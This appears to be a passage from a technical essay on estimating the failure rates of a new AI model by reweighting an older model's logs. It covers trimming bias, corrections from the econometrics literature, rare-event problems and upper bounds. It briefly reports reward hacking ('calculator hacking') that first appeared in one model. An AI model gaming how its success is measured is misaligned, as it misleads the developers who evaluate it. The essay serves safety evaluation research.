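Sasaki and Ura (2018), in *Inference for moments of ratios with robustness against large trimming bias*, express the part of an average that trimming removes in terms of the distribution of the denominators. They write the target as the average of B/A. For a treatment effect, A is the probability of the treatment a person received, and B is the outcome, with a minus sign for untreated people. Let τ(a) be the density of A at a, multiplied by the average of B when A = a. Trimming observations with A below h then removes the integral of τ(a)/a from 0 to h.

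If τ is smooth and the average of B/A exists, τ(0) must be zero, since otherwise the integral would be infinite. Near zero, τ(a) is therefore about τ′(0) · a, and the missing part is about h · τ′(0). Sasaki and Ura estimate the slope τ′(0) from observations with A below h, and use higher derivatives to remove further terms. They include the noise of the correction in the standard error and use ordinary normal quantiles, so the researcher never has to estimate γ.

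With a power-law tail, the smoothness assumption fails whenever γ is below 2, unless the average of B is zero at the edge. The density of A near zero behaves like a^(γ−1). At γ = 1.5 this is √a, whose slope at zero is infinite. Trimming bias is also most harmful when γ is below 2.

*Average treatment effect estimates robust to the “limited overlap” problem* (Sasaki and Ura, 2022) supplies a later version as a command for the statistics program Stata. This version regresses B on a polynomial in A and uses the fitted curve's derivatives at zero, starting with the slope. Because the formula has no term for the curve's height at zero, it removes the leading part of the bias only if the average of B tends to zero along with A. In a treatment effect, the positive outcomes of participants and the negative entries of non-participants may cancel as A approaches zero. A failure rate has no negative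 entries, so the failures themselves would have to disappear as A approaches zero.

The 2018 simulations compare four methods over 10,000 samples per design. The true treatment effect is 1. The designs use five or ten characteristics and vary how much participation depends on them, from not at all to strongly. These are the results for ten characteristics and strong dependence.

| Method | Root mean squared error, n = 1,000 | Coverage of 95% interval, n = 500 | Coverage, n = 1,000 |
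|---|---|---|---|
| Data-chosen threshold with correction | 0.092 | 92.9% | 93.7% |
| Data-chosen threshold, no correction | 0.085 | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Fixed threshold of 0.1 | 0.082 | 86.3% | 79.3% |
| No trimming | 0.135 | 90.8% | 91.7% |

The correction slightly reduces accuracy and brings coverage to nearly 95%. However, the characteristics in this design are normal and participation follows a logistic model, so 1/e(X) is 1 plus a lognormal variable, and all its moments are finite. Even the hardest design therefore tests the correction with large weights but not with infinite variance.

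The 2022 simulations use characteristics with much heavier tails, so P[e(X) ≤ x] falls more slowly than any power of x. In the most extreme design, with 200 people, the correction cut the root mean squared error from 0.831 to 0.194. It did not improve coverage, which was 93.4% with the correction and 94.8% without trimming. Sasaki and Ura ran only 500 samples per design, so each coverage figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. Samples of 200 or 400 also contain very few people from the far tail.

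### Trimming by the weighted outcome

Chaudhuri and Hill trim by the weighted outcome Z instead of the weight. They subtract the sample mean from every Z, drop the k observations that are then largest in absolute value, and average the rest. They let k grow more slowly than log n. In their simulations, k is a quarter of log n, rounded to the nearest whole number, so they drop one observation out of 100 and two out of 1,000.

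The correction extrapolates the tail of Z instead of the outcome. Suppose that the chance of a Z above t is d · t^(−κ), where κ is the tail index of Z and equals γ for outcomes of 0 and 1. If a share k/n of the observations exceeds the cut-off, the part of the average that lies above it is

d^(1/κ) · (κ/(κ−1)) · (k/n)^(1−1/κ).

Chaudhuri and Hill estimate d and κ separately for the positive and negative tails, using a larger number m of extreme observations. For the positive tail, they estimate 1/κ by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each of the m − 1 largest values to the m-th largest. They then add the positive tail's missing part and subtract the negative tail's.

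The bias can be large relative to the standard error even when trimming drops few observations. In the million-person example, with κ = 1.5 and d = 1/6, the rule drops the three people with weights above about 1,460. This lowers the estimate by 0.013, which is 2.6% of the true value and three times the standard error of the trimmed estimate. The correction is also sensitive to κ when the tail is heavy, because it contains the factor κ/(κ−1). This factor is 3 at κ = 1.5, 6 at 1.2 and 11 at 1.1, so a small error in κ can nearly double the correction.

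Chaudhuri and Hill choose the m that brings the corrected estimate closest to the untrimmed average, and they apply the correction only if it moves the trimmed estimate closer to that average. They use the untrimmed average as the target because it is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over repeated samples. In any single sample, though, it still contains the error that trimming was meant to remove, and for positive outcomes with γ = 1.5 it is too low about two times in three.

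Their Monte Carlo study uses 10,000 samples per design, each with 100 to 1,000 people. Where participation depended strongly on the characteristic, the untrimmed estimate was far from normally distributed and its tests rejected at the wrong rate. Dropping one or two values of Z gave an approximately normal estimate with low bias and rejection rates near the stated level. Trimming by the characteristic gave comparable results only after removing between 29% and 43% of the sample. At n = 1,000, that meant removing 290 people, compared with two when trimming by Z. Removing only one or two people by characteristic helped little, because most people with an extreme probability received the treatment that was likely for them. Their weights are close to 1, so dropping them leaves the real outliers in place.

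These runs test the trimming far better than the correction. Chaudhuri and Hill draw the outcomes from distributions that are symmetric around zero and independent of the characteristic, so in the main design the amounts trimmed from the two tails cancel and leave no bias to correct. They report similar results after shifting the participation equation to make the tails of Z unequal. The shift changes the weights, but the outcomes are still symmetric around zero at any given weight, so the trimmed amounts should still cancel. The runs therefore do not show how well the correction works for outcomes that are never negative.

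### Doubly robust estimation

The corrections so far repair a weighted average, whereas a doubly robust estimator applies the weights only to the errors of an outcome model. Let μ(X) be the true average outcome under treatment for people with characteristics X, and let μ̂(X) and ê(X) be estimates of μ(X) and e(X). With clipping at b, the estimator is the sample average of

μ̂(X) + D · (Y − μ̂(X)) / max(ê(X), b).

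Researchers usually fit μ̂ and ê on one part of the sample and apply them to another, a practice called cross-fitting.

The name comes from what happens when one of the two models is wrong. Without clipping, the expected error for a person with characteristics X is

(μ̂(X) − μ(X)) · (1 − e(X)/ê(X)),

which is zero if either the outcome model or the probability model is correct. When both are slightly wrong, the error is a product of two small numbers. Small probabilities weaken this protection. If e(X) is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0005, the second factor is −1 and the whole prediction error passes through, although the probability was off by only 0.0005.

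If the probabilities are known exactly, as they are for a developer who can compute them for both models, only clipping causes bias. For a person with e(X) below b, the bias is (μ̂(X) − μ(X)) · (1 − e(X)/b). How well the estimator works then depends on how well μ̂ predicts the outcome where the data contain almost no examples.

Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, proves that the textbook interval can reach 95% coverage in the limit even when γ is below 2. The threshold b must shrink as n grows, but slowly enough to keep the noise normal. Both models must also be accurate for every kind of person, not just on average. If they are equally accurate, their largest errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/(2+γ)). This rate is n^(−1/4) at γ = 2 and approaches n^(−1/3) as γ falls to 1. Dorn also shows that when the errors shrink too slowly, coverage can fall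 to zero whatever sequence of thresholds the researcher uses.

Heavy tails make this accuracy harder to reach, because participants are scarce where the estimator depends on the predictions. With one characteristic, the guarantee holds for γ above 5/3 if the outcome and the probability both change at a bounded rate. With d characteristics, it holds for γ above 2(d+1)/(d+2) if the outcome changes at a bounded rate and the probability is infinitely smooth. This second threshold is 1.33 for one characteristic, 1.83 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred. Smoother outcomes lower both thresholds.

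To choose b, Dorn computes S(b), the sample average of D/max(ê(X), b)², and takes the largest b at which

√(S(b)/n) ≥ b² · S(b) + b · (share of the sample with ê(X) ≤ b).

The left side stands for the standard error and the right side for a rough bound on the bias. The rule doesn't use outcomes, so a researcher can fix the threshold before seeing them. In the million-person example, the rule gives b = 0.013 and clips the weights at 77, compared with the cut-off of 10,000 that suited plain weighting. About 11% of people then fall below the threshold. If the model's predictions for them are 0.05 too low, the estimate is too low by 0.0038, or 2.3 standard errors.

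Dorn tested the estimator on 5,000 simulated samples at each size, with γ = 1.8, one characteristic and flexible curves for both models. Coverage was 93.5% with 10,000 observations and 95.3% with 100,000. Clipped weighting without the outcome model showed the bias that theory predicts. In this design, the outcome follows a fairly simple curve toward its value at the edge, so the simulation confirms the theorem in a case where extrapolation is easy.

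### Changing the question: fixed trimming

The most common practice avoids extrapolation. *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (Crump, Hotz, Imbens and Mitnik, 2009) proposed a rule of thumb that drops all participants and non-participants whose probability of participating is below 0.1 or above 0.9. No remaining weight exceeds 10, so the ordinary normal limit applies. The estimate now describes only the people who remain, which changes the estimand (the quantity being estimated).

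There is a reasonable case for this. The rule selects the group whose average effect the data can determine most precisely. It does not use outcomes, so researchers cannot use it to trim toward a result they prefer. It also requires no assumption about people for whom there is almost no evidence. For some questions the retained group is also the relevant one, for example if a policy would affect only people who might plausibly either receive the treatment or not.

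If readers take the result as an estimate for everyone, its bias is the share of people dropped multiplied by the difference in average effect between those kept and those dropped. More data narrows the interval but does not reduce this bias. The fixed threshold in the table has a different bias, because Sasaki and Ura shrink the terms with A below 0.1 towards zero and still divide by the full sample size. In their simulations the treatment effect is the same for everyone, so the bias comes from the shrunken terms and not from differences in effect between those kept and those dropped. More data does not reduce this bias either, and coverage fell from 86.3% to 79.3% when the sample doubled. Sasaki and Ura also point out that standard software gives the wrong standard error even for the retained group, because it ignores that the data determined who was kept.

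Two applications show how much the distortion from a fixed threshold varies. In one, Sasaki and Ura used 142,867 first births in Pennsylvania to estimate the effect of smoking during pregnancy on the chance of a low birth weight. The untrimmed estimate was an increase of 4.07 percentage points and the corrected one 3.99, both with standard errors of about 0.3. The fixed threshold gave an estimate about a third smaller, 2.59, that appeared more precise, with a standard error of 0.19. As in the simulations, some of that gap may come from the shrunken terms rather than a different effect among the mothers kept after trimming.

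The other application concerns right heart catheterisation, a procedure for monitoring very ill patients. Dorn reports that fixed trimming discards 18% of the patients and gives an estimated increase in mortality of 5.8 percentage points from the procedure. Clipping at a threshold chosen from the data, which keeps every patient, gave an estimate of 6.1 points and raised the standard error only from 1.7 to 1.8. Together the estimates imply an increase of 7.4 points among the discarded patients, though the difference between 7.4 and 5.8 could easily be noise. Trimming changed the estimate little here, but showing this required an estimate for the full population.

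The choice of correction may matter more than the choice of threshold. On data from the same study, Sasaki and Ura's Stata command gave a fall of 10.4 points in 30-day survival, with a standard error of 3.1, and plain weighting gave a fall of 5.3 points, with a standard error of 4.3. The 10.4 differs substantially from Dorn's 6.1, although both methods were built for weak overlap. This gap can't be attributed to the correction alone, because Dorn's estimator also uses an outcome model.

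A developer who trims at a fixed threshold measures only the failures that the old model also produces fairly often, and misses new ones.

### What the corrections have in common

All the heavy-tail results above require γ > 1. If γ is 1 or less, a positive share of people could have e(X) = 0. These people never take part, so no sample contains their outcomes.

These corrections also require a regular tail when the variance is infinite. Ma and Wang assume regular variation, Chaudhuri and Hill assume a power law for the weighted outcome, and Dorn assumes upper and lower bounds that follow the same power. A group of people concentrated at one tiny probability would violate these assumptions and can add a large bias while adding little to the observed variance.

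The outcome must also change smoothly near the edge, and enough participants there must have recorded outcomes to fit a curve. Chaudhuri and Hill rely on a similar condition, although they do not fit a curve to the outcome. When the outcome is 0 or 1, a steady power law in the weighted outcome implies that the share of ones levels off as the weights grow.

To see what happens without smoothness, suppose that in the million-person example the outcome is 1 for everybody with e(X) below 0.001 and, as before, for half of the others. The people below 0.001 are 3.2% of the population, but only about ten of them take part. Among the 7,700 participants in the window, these ten raise the fitted line at zero only from 0.500 to 0.504, while the correct value is now 1. With a cut-off of 100, the corrected estimate is too low by 0.015, or about five standard errors.

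An analyst who looked at those ten people separately would see that all ten outcomes were 1. If the change began at 0.0001 instead, a sample would contain an average of one third of a participant beyond that point. Most samples would then show no sign of the change, and the corrected estimate would still be 0.005 too low.

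## Calculation: the same corrections when the outcome is rare

In the million-person example, half of all outcomes were 1. Harmful outputs are much rarer. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted that one kind of misbehaviour by OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, and later measured 35.2. A failure rate p of 1 in 100,000 is therefore realistic. The calculations below apply Ma and Wang's formulas to this case, which they did not work out themselves.

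### The threshold depends on the expected number of failures

Suppose that the new model's outputs are harmful at the same rate p whatever their weight. The average outcome near the edge, μ1(0), and the average squared outcome, μ2(0), are then both p. The rule for the threshold that minimises the mean squared error becomes

b · P[e ≤ b] = p / (2n · p²) = 1 / (2np).

The number of logs n now matters only through np, the expected number of failures in n fresh runs of the new model. A million logs with p = 0.00001 give np = 10, so the threshold is the same as for 20 logs with p = 0.5.

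This calculation keeps the earlier distribution, P[e ≤ x] = √x, for which γ = 1.5. Since e = 1/w, two thirds of the logs have weight 0, because the new model would not write them, and the rest have weights of 1 or more. With np = 10, the right-hand side of the rule is 0.05. b√b equals 0.05 at b = 0.136, so trimming drops every weight above 7.4, compared with a cut-off of 10,000 when half the outcomes were 1.

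The relative bias is √0.136, or 37%. The relative variance is A(b)/(np), with A(b) = 1/√b − 1 = 1.71, which gives a relative standard error of 41%. Together they give a root mean squared error of 55% of the true rate. About 326,000 labelled fresh runs would give the same error.

An output with weight w appears in the old model's logs 1/w times as often as among the new model's outputs. The average of 1/w over the new model's outputs is one third here, so the million logs contain about 3.3 harmful outputs that contribute to the estimate. The expected number with weights above the cut-off is 0.17. Trimming removes no failures in 85% of samples, but as in the earlier example, the estimate is still too low on average, here by 37%.

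In 39% of samples, at most two harmful logs remain after trimming, and the textbook interval then usually lies entirely below the true rate. Those samples alone make the nominal 95% interval miss the true rate more than a quarter of the time.

Research on rare events in other settings also finds that accuracy depends mainly on the number of events (here, failures). Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, studied logistic regression, a standard model for predicting a yes/no outcome from recorded characteristics. He let the event become rarer as the data grew, and proved that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of events, however many non-events accompany them. Discarding most of the non-events loses no accuracy as long as the remaining ones far outnumber the events. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*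 (2025) reports the same pattern for statistical tests, whose power seems to depend on the number of events.

Wang's theorem requires np to grow without limit. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) covers the case where np tends to 0. It shows that, for any fixed percentage below 100, the chance that an estimate from fresh runs is wrong by more than that percentage tends to 1.

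For reweighted logs, np must also be large compared with the weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that estimating a rare event's probability to within a small relative error takes about exp(L) samples, where L is the average of log(w/p) over the new model's failures. This exp(L) is the geometric mean of those failures' weights, divided by p, so np must exceed that geometric mean. In the example the mean is e², or about 7.4, and np = 10 is barely above it. But the weights vary so much that the theorem allows the required np to be well above or below 7.4.

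### What the corrections do with three harmful logs

Ma and Wang's bias correction fits a line to the logs with e below h. The standard window depends on n, not on the outcomes, so h is still 0.081, which means weights above 12. The window holds about 7,700 logs that the new model might have written, but the expected number of harmful ones among them is 0.08. In 93% of samples the window contains no harmful logs, so the fitted line is zero everywhere and the correction adds nothing. In most of the others it contains one, and the correction adds about five times the true failure rate. The correction averages out to the right amount over many samples, but that doesn't help a developer who has only one sample.

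The example also violates a condition of the theorem behind the correction. For a straight line, n · b⁵ · P[e ≤ b] must tend to 0, which keeps the trimmed region small compared with the window. Here the quantity is 17, and the window lies entirely inside the trimmed region.

If the curve's height is of order p, a straight line misses it by roughly p·h², and the variance of the fit is roughly p / (n · h · P[e ≤ h]). Setting the square of this error equal to the variance gives np · h⁵ · P[e ≤ h] = 1, with np again in place of n. The solution, h = 0.66, is a better window. It covers most of the range of e, so the fit is hardly local, and it still contains an average of only 1.8 harmful logs from which to estimate two coefficients.

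Subsampling fails more visibly. A subsample of n/log n is about 72,000 logs, with 0.24 harmful ones on average, and 79% of subsamples contain none. In those subsamples, the estimate and standard error are both zero, so the self-normalised statistic is a negative number divided by zero. If a developer reads this as minus infinity, the upper end of the interval is infinite, or 1 once capped, which is safe but uninformative.

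Discarding those subsamples is worse. Suppose the three harmful logs have weights of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5, which are typical values here. The estimate is then 5.3 failures per million, with a standard error of 3.2. Every remaining subsample has 72,000 logs, including at least one of the three harmful ones, so its estimate is at least 16 per million. All the ratios are therefore positive, and subtracting them puts both ends of the interval below the estimate. Without re-trimming the subsamples, the interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.1 per million, which excludes both the estimate and the true rate of 10.

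Chaudhuri and Hill's method drops the largest weighted outcomes, three of them for a million observations. A sample contains 3.3 harmful logs on average, so dropping three leaves no failures in 57% of samples. The method is then meant to correct for the dropped outcomes by extrapolating the tail, which uses the ratio of the largest values to a somewhat smaller one. Beyond the third or fourth largest value, the smaller value comes from a harmless log and equals zero, so the ratio is undefined.

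Dorn's doubly robust estimator doesn't break down in this way, but it needs a different threshold. His rule ignores outcomes, so it still clips the weights at 77. If the outcome model predicts a harm rate near zero everywhere, the relative bias is only 8%, but the relative standard error is 103%. A good outcome model would reduce this noise, but it would have to learn what harm looks like from three examples, unless the developer already has a reliable classifier. Sasaki and Ura's correction is unsuitable because, as noted earlier, it assumes that failures disappear as e approaches zero.

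About 3.6% of samples contain no harmful log of positive weight. In those samples, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, with or without trimming. Williams and colleagues handle zero counts in their fresh samples by adding half a failure, which works because every fresh output has a weight of 1. In a million logs, half a failure adds 0.5 per million to the estimate if its weight is 1 and 5,000 per million if its weight is 10,000, and we cannot tell from logs without a failure which weight is right.

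### Inherited failures and new failures

All of this assumed that failures are spread evenly over the weights, which is a generous assumption. The trimming bias can be written without it. Trimming at c loses the average of wH over the logs with w > c, and reweighting turns that average into a probability under the new model:

E0[wH, counting only w > c] = P1(H = 1 and w > c).

Dividing by the failure rate p gives

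relative trimming bias = P1(w > c | H = 1),

the share of the new model's failures that have a weight above c. This holds at every sample size and for any distribution of weights. In the four-output table of the first section it was 40%, the share of output D. In the example above it is the 37%.

A developer can't work out this share from general measures of overlap. They might generate unlabelled outputs from the new model and find that 1% of them have weights above c, but if only one output in 100,000 is harmful, that 1% could contain all of the failures or none.

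The weights of the failures depend on whether the old model also produced them. Suppose retraining has halved the rate of a known failure without otherwise changing how it appears. Each instance then has a weight of 0.5. Trimming at any c above 0.5 removes none of them, and by the variance formula a million logs give the same precision as two million fresh runs. For inherited failures that have become rarer, old logs are therefore better data than fresh runs, and none of the corrections is needed.

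A failure that first appears in the new model has an enormous weight, because the old model almost never produced it. Williams and colleagues describe one such failure, "calculator hacking", as a form of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting how success is measured) that was new in GPT-5.1. Logs from earlier models would have contained little evidence of it. Logs from GPT-5.1 contain it, so for later models it counts as inherited.

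The next table gives a new model one failure of each kind.

| Failure | Old model, per million | New model, per million | Weight | Expected in a million logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| New | 0.0006 | 6 | 10,000 | 0.0006 |
| Both | 8.0006 | 10 | | 8.0006 |

A typical million logs contain eight inherited failures of weight 0.5 and no new ones. The estimate is 4 failures per million with a standard error of 1.4, and the 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 6.8. A developer would conclude that the failure rate has halved, when it has risen from 8 to 10 per million. Trimming does not cause this error, because the sample has no weights to trim. About one million-log sample in 1,700 contains a new failure, and that single log raises the estimated failure rate to about 1%, a thousand times the true rate.

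The true standard error is 245 per million, and the average weight of the new model's failures is about 6,000. By the variance formula, the million logs give an estimate only as precise as 167 fresh runs would. A million fresh runs would contain six new failures on average, with a 1 in 400 chance of containing none.

Local regression cannot recover the missing failures either. Any logs with weights in the thousands are nearly always harmless, so the fitted curve is zero near the edge, as it would be for a safe model.

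*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this kind of error can go undetected. In its example, the rare event is that a normal variable falls either above a high threshold γ or below −kγ, and the researcher samples from a distribution centred on γ. Unless the sample is enormous, the estimate is close to the probability of the upper region alone, yet the relative error computed from the sample looks acceptable. With k = 1, the two regions are equally likely, so the estimate misses half the probability.

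Chatterjee and Diaconis prove more generally that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, and the same size works however far apart the two distributions are. The bound on that size is extremely large, so they offer the theorem as a conceptual proof that the diagnostic is flawed. They propose watching the largest weight's share of the total instead, but give a counterexample to this proposal too. The old model chooses uniformly among N outputs, and the new one puts half its probability on one of them. When n is large but still much smaller than N, the sample will probably miss that output. All the weights will then equal one half, and the diagnostic will not detect the problem.

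Checking the identity E0[w] = 1 would detect that counterexample, because the average weight would be one half instead of 1. The same check would not detect the new failure in the table, which makes up six in a million of the new model's outputs. Leaving it out lowers the expected average weight by 0.000006, far less than ordinary sampling error.

Researchers who design their own samples have long known that estimates can go wrong when a rare event has several causes. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, found that a standard way of choosing the sampling distribution can do worse than plain sampling, and can even give infinite variance. Their examples all involve more than one route to the rare event, and their solution is to give explicit weight to the less likely routes. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event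 Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn of the same problem for language models: an estimate can collapse if the sampler under-samples some kinds of failure, even when it produces more failures overall. They can retrain their sampler, but nobody can change the sampler that produced old logs.

*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) weights individual situation-action pairs instead of whole trajectories, which avoids multiplying together a ratio for every step. The weights still become large for pairs that the new policy produces often and the old one produced rarely.

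### Pooling, graded scores and larger logs

Pooling many types of failure helps a developer estimate their overall rate, but it doesn't help detect a new type. Pooling a hundred types, each with a rate of 1 in 100,000, raises np from 10 to 1,000. With the even spread of the first example, the relative bias falls to 8% and the relative standard error to 11%. But if 99 of the types are inherited and the hundredth is new, the pooled estimate misses all of the new type's failures, even though they are only 1% of the total.

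A graded harm score gives the corrections more usable data than a yes/no label. If most outputs score above zero, there are thousands of useful observations near the edge, and hardly any subsample has a standard error of zero. However, this method estimates the average score, and a developer still has to derive the rate of serious harm from it.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event's probability into conditional probabilities for successive score levels. For example, if each of five levels is reached by a tenth of the outputs at the level before, the event's probability is 1 in 100,000. In a fixed set of logs, splitting does not improve the estimate by itself. Each conditional probability is a ratio of two weighted sums, and the intermediate sums cancel when the ratios are multiplied, leaving the original estimate, still based on 3.3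 harmful logs. Splitting helps when the researcher can draw new samples at each level or is willing to assume how the tail of the scores continues.

The score may also be hard to obtain. Yang and colleagues point out that it must take informative values on outputs that are not failures. They add that learning such a score from ordinary runs is also a rare-event problem, since only one run in 1/p fails. An existing judge could provide scores without this training, but a new kind of failure need not be an extreme version of something that already scores moderately high.

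The remaining option is to use many more logs. In the table, p stays at 1 in 100,000, with the same even spread as in the first example.

| Logs | Expected failures np | Cut-off for weights | Relative bias | Relative standard error | Harmful logs in the standard regression window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 7.4 | 37% | 41% | 0.08 |
| 10 million | 100 | 34 | 17% | 22% | 0.4 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 160 | 8% | 11% | 2.2 |
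| 1 billion | 10,000 | 740 | 4% | 5% | 12 |

Subsampling becomes usable with fewer logs than local regression. At 10 million logs, 13% of subsamples contain no harmful log, which is enough to make a 2.5% quantile unreliable, but at 100 million each subsample contains about 18 harmful logs. Local regression needs around a billion logs with the standard window, or fewer with the window based on np. Rarity alone therefore increases the number of logs these methods need, but a large service with cheap, accurate labels could collect enough to use them.

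These corrections don't work for new kinds of failure, because more logs help only in proportion to how often the old model failed in the same way. For the new failure in the two-failure table, a 95% chance of seeing even one example would take 5 billion logs from the old model or 500,000 runs of the new one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) accordingly runs the system under test itself to bound the chance of a failure mode that testing has not yet revealed.

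The subsampling interval has another weakness that larger logs do not remove. *Asymptotic Size and a Problem with Subsampling* (Andrews and Guggenberger, 2010) shows that tests based on subsampling can reject a true hypothesis more often than their stated level, even in the limit. This can happen when the shape of the limit distribution jumps as a parameter changes, because the theory does not hold uniformly over that parameter. For a failure rate, the problem arises when np stays small as n grows. For any number of logs, some failure rates are so low that most subsamples contain no failures, so an interval that works at 1 in 100,000 with a billion logs is still not honest over all failure rates.

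## Finite-sample theory: which end of the interval can be guaranteed

The econometric corrections guarantee correct coverage only as the sample grows, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a bound that holds at the sample size in hand. Reweighted logs always give a valid lower bound on the failure rate, but this shows only that the new model fails at least that often. To judge whether the model is safe, the developer needs an upper bound, which requires information about outputs that the logs hardly ever contain.

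### Why the lower bound is easy

Let Z = wH be the weighted failure for one log. Z is never negative but can be very large, and its average under the old model is the failure rate p. Suppose at first that the developer knows nothing else about Z.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 20 times its mean at most 5% of the time. A single observation of Z, divided by 20, is therefore a valid 95% lower bound on p, no matter how heavy the tail of the weights is.

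More data gives a better lower bound, which can be derived from a betting game. To test a candidate rate m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction t of their current wealth on each log. Every unit staked returns Z/m, so each log multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 − t + tZ/m. If p is no larger than m, each unit staked returns at most one unit on average. The expected final wealth is then at most 1, so the gambler ends with 20 units or more at most 5% of the time. A developer can reject m when the gambler ends with at least 20 units, and the smallest m not rejected is the lower bound. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, proved that the 5% guarantee still holds if the developer picks the most profitable t after seeing the logs. This doesn't follow from the argument for a fixed t, because picking t afterward can raise the expected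 wealth above 1.

In the earlier sample of a million logs, three were harmful, with weights of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5. This method gives a lower bound of 0.8 failures per million. The true rate was 10 per million, so the bound is correct, and it requires no assumption about the largest weight.

The lower bound also remains valid under trimming and clipping. Both can only reduce Z, so the average of the reduced values is at most p, and a valid lower bound on that average is also a valid lower bound on p. This is useful for measuring a benefit, such as the share of tasks that a new model solves. A harm calls for an upper bound, which this inequality does not provide.

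### Why the upper bound is hard

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that data alone cannot give a useful upper bound in this situation. For any distribution of Z, we can replace the value of Z with a huge number M with a tiny probability ε. A sample of n logs contains no M with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is nearly 1 if ε is much smaller than 1/n. Any bound computed from such a sample is the same as before, but the mean has risen by about εM, which can be as large as we like. A 95% upper bound has to cover this new mean too, whatever M is, so it must be infinite at least 95% of the time.

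The lower bound can be guaranteed because Z cannot fall below zero. Zhu and Duchi point out that a guarantee fails when Z may, with small probability, take an extreme value in the unfavourable direction. For a lower bound that direction is downward, and zero limits how far Z can fall.

Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, restates the original theorem for classes of distributions whose means include every real number. If a method is certain to return an interval with a finite lower end for even one distribution in the class, its lowest coverage over the class is zero. The same is true for a finite upper end. The result still holds if the researcher keeps sampling until the data look convincing, as long as the sampling eventually stops. The usual remedy is a known range for the outcomes, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal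 Prediction* (2024) concludes that any method valid for all distributions needs bounded outcomes.

Importance weights have no useful natural range. Even if no token is more than twice as likely under the new model as under the old one, a 500-token response can have a weight as large as 2^500, or about 10^150.

### The weights have to average 1

However, the developer also knows that the weights of all outputs, harmful and harmless, average 1 under the old model. If the logged weights average less than 1, the developer can use the shortfall to estimate how much of the new model's output the logs have missed, as in the earlier example where every logged weight was one half.

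*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advertisement placement, turns this into a confidence interval. Split the failure rate at a cut-off c:

p = E0[wH, counting only w ≤ c] + P1(H = 1 and w > c).

The last term is the trimming bias. Nobody knows how many of the outputs with weights above c are harmful, but at worst all of them are, so

p ≤ E0[wH, counting only w ≤ c] + P1(w > c).

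Call P1(w > c) the dropped share. Since the weights average 1, it satisfies

P1(w > c) = 1 − E0[w, counting only w ≤ c].

Both averages on the right-hand sides now involve values between 0 and c, so the known-range remedy applies to them. The bound holds even when overlap fails, because an output the old model never writes has infinite weight and its probability counts towards the dropped share.

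According to the study, the way to narrow a wide interval depends on what makes it wide. If the cause is sampling error, more data of the same kind will help. If the cause is the dropped share, the operator should change how the system collects data, for instance by randomising more. An advertising platform could soon make that change, but it isn't an option for a developer who has only last year's logs. The study sets its cut-off at the fifth-largest weight in the data, which it describes as a slight abuse of the theory because the cut-off should be chosen beforehand.

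If none of the n logs is harmful, the first term has a simple bound. By the rule of three, failures with weights up to c can make up at most about 3/n of the old model's outputs, and each counts at most c times, which gives

p ≤ 3c/n + P1(w > c).

Raising c shrinks the dropped share but increases 3c/n. With c = 1 and nothing dropped, the formula reduces to the ordinary rule of three.

In the example with an inherited and a new failure, the textbook interval ran from 1.2 to 6.8 per million and missed the true rate of 10. If only the new failure has a weight above 10, trimming at c = 10 drops a share of 6 per million. The eight inherited failures in the logs, each with a weight of 0.5, give a 95% upper bound of about 34 per million for the rest. The total bound of 40 per million is loose, but it covers the true rate because it allows for failures that never appeared in the logs.

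### How many logs an upper bound takes

The cost depends on how the weights are distributed. A simple model starts from the fact that log w is a sum of several hundred terms, one per token. If those terms are only weakly related, the sum is roughly normal, which makes w lognormal. Let σ² be the variance of log w. Under the old model its mean must be −σ²/2, since otherwise the weights would not average 1. Reweighting to the new model moves the mean to +σ²/2 and leaves the variance unchanged. The KL divergence is the mean of log w under the new model, so

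KL = σ²/2.

The KL therefore determines the whole distribution of the weights. It is measured here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A response of 500 tokens that contribute 0.01 nats each has a KL of 5. Whether real models produce such weights is an empirical question, which the next section covers.

Suppose a developer wants to show that the failure rate is at most 0.00002, or 20 per million, and allows 0.00001 for each of the two terms, the dropped share and 3c/n. A normal variable has a 0.00001 chance of lying more than 4.26 standard deviations above its mean, so the cut-off satisfies log c = KL + 4.26σ. Setting 3c/n to 0.00001 then gives n = 300,000 × c.

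| KL, in nats | Cut-off c | Clean logs needed if the dropped share is known | Clean logs needed if the logs must supply everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 117 | 35 million | 12 billion |
| 2 | 37,000 | 11 billion | 360 billion |
| 5 | 110 million | 32 trillion | 150 trillion |

Fresh sampling needs 150,000 clean runs for the same bound, whatever the KL.

At a KL of 0.5, the models are close by any ordinary standard, since a typical output of the new model is only about 1.6 times as likely as it is under the old one. The logs still have to outnumber the fresh runs by more than 200 to 1. At a KL of 5, the ratio is about 200 million to 1, which would require 32 trillion labelled logs, more than any company has.

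A few harmful logs would not change the bound much. An inherited failure that has a weight of 0.5 and that the old model produced 8 times per million adds about 4 per million to the bound.

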